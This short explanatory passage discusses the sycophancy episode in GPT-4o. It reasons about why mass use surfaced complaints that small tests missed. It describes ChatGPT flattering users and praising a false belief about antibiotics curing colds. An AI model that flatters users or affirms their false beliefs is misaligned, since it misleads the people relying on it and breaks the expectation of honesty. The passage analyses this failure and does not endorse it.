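The number of people involved makes these facts easier to reconcile. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 had recognised the problem and complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints, while a small test could easily have included no such person. Users could also compare experiences, and a compliment that seemed pleasant may look suspicious once they learn that everybody gets it.

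But people complained mainly about the model's manner, which they could judge without knowing whether its answers were true. Someone who believed that antibiotics cure colds, and was praised by ChatGPT for good sense, might have found the praise excessive without doubting what it said about antibiotics.
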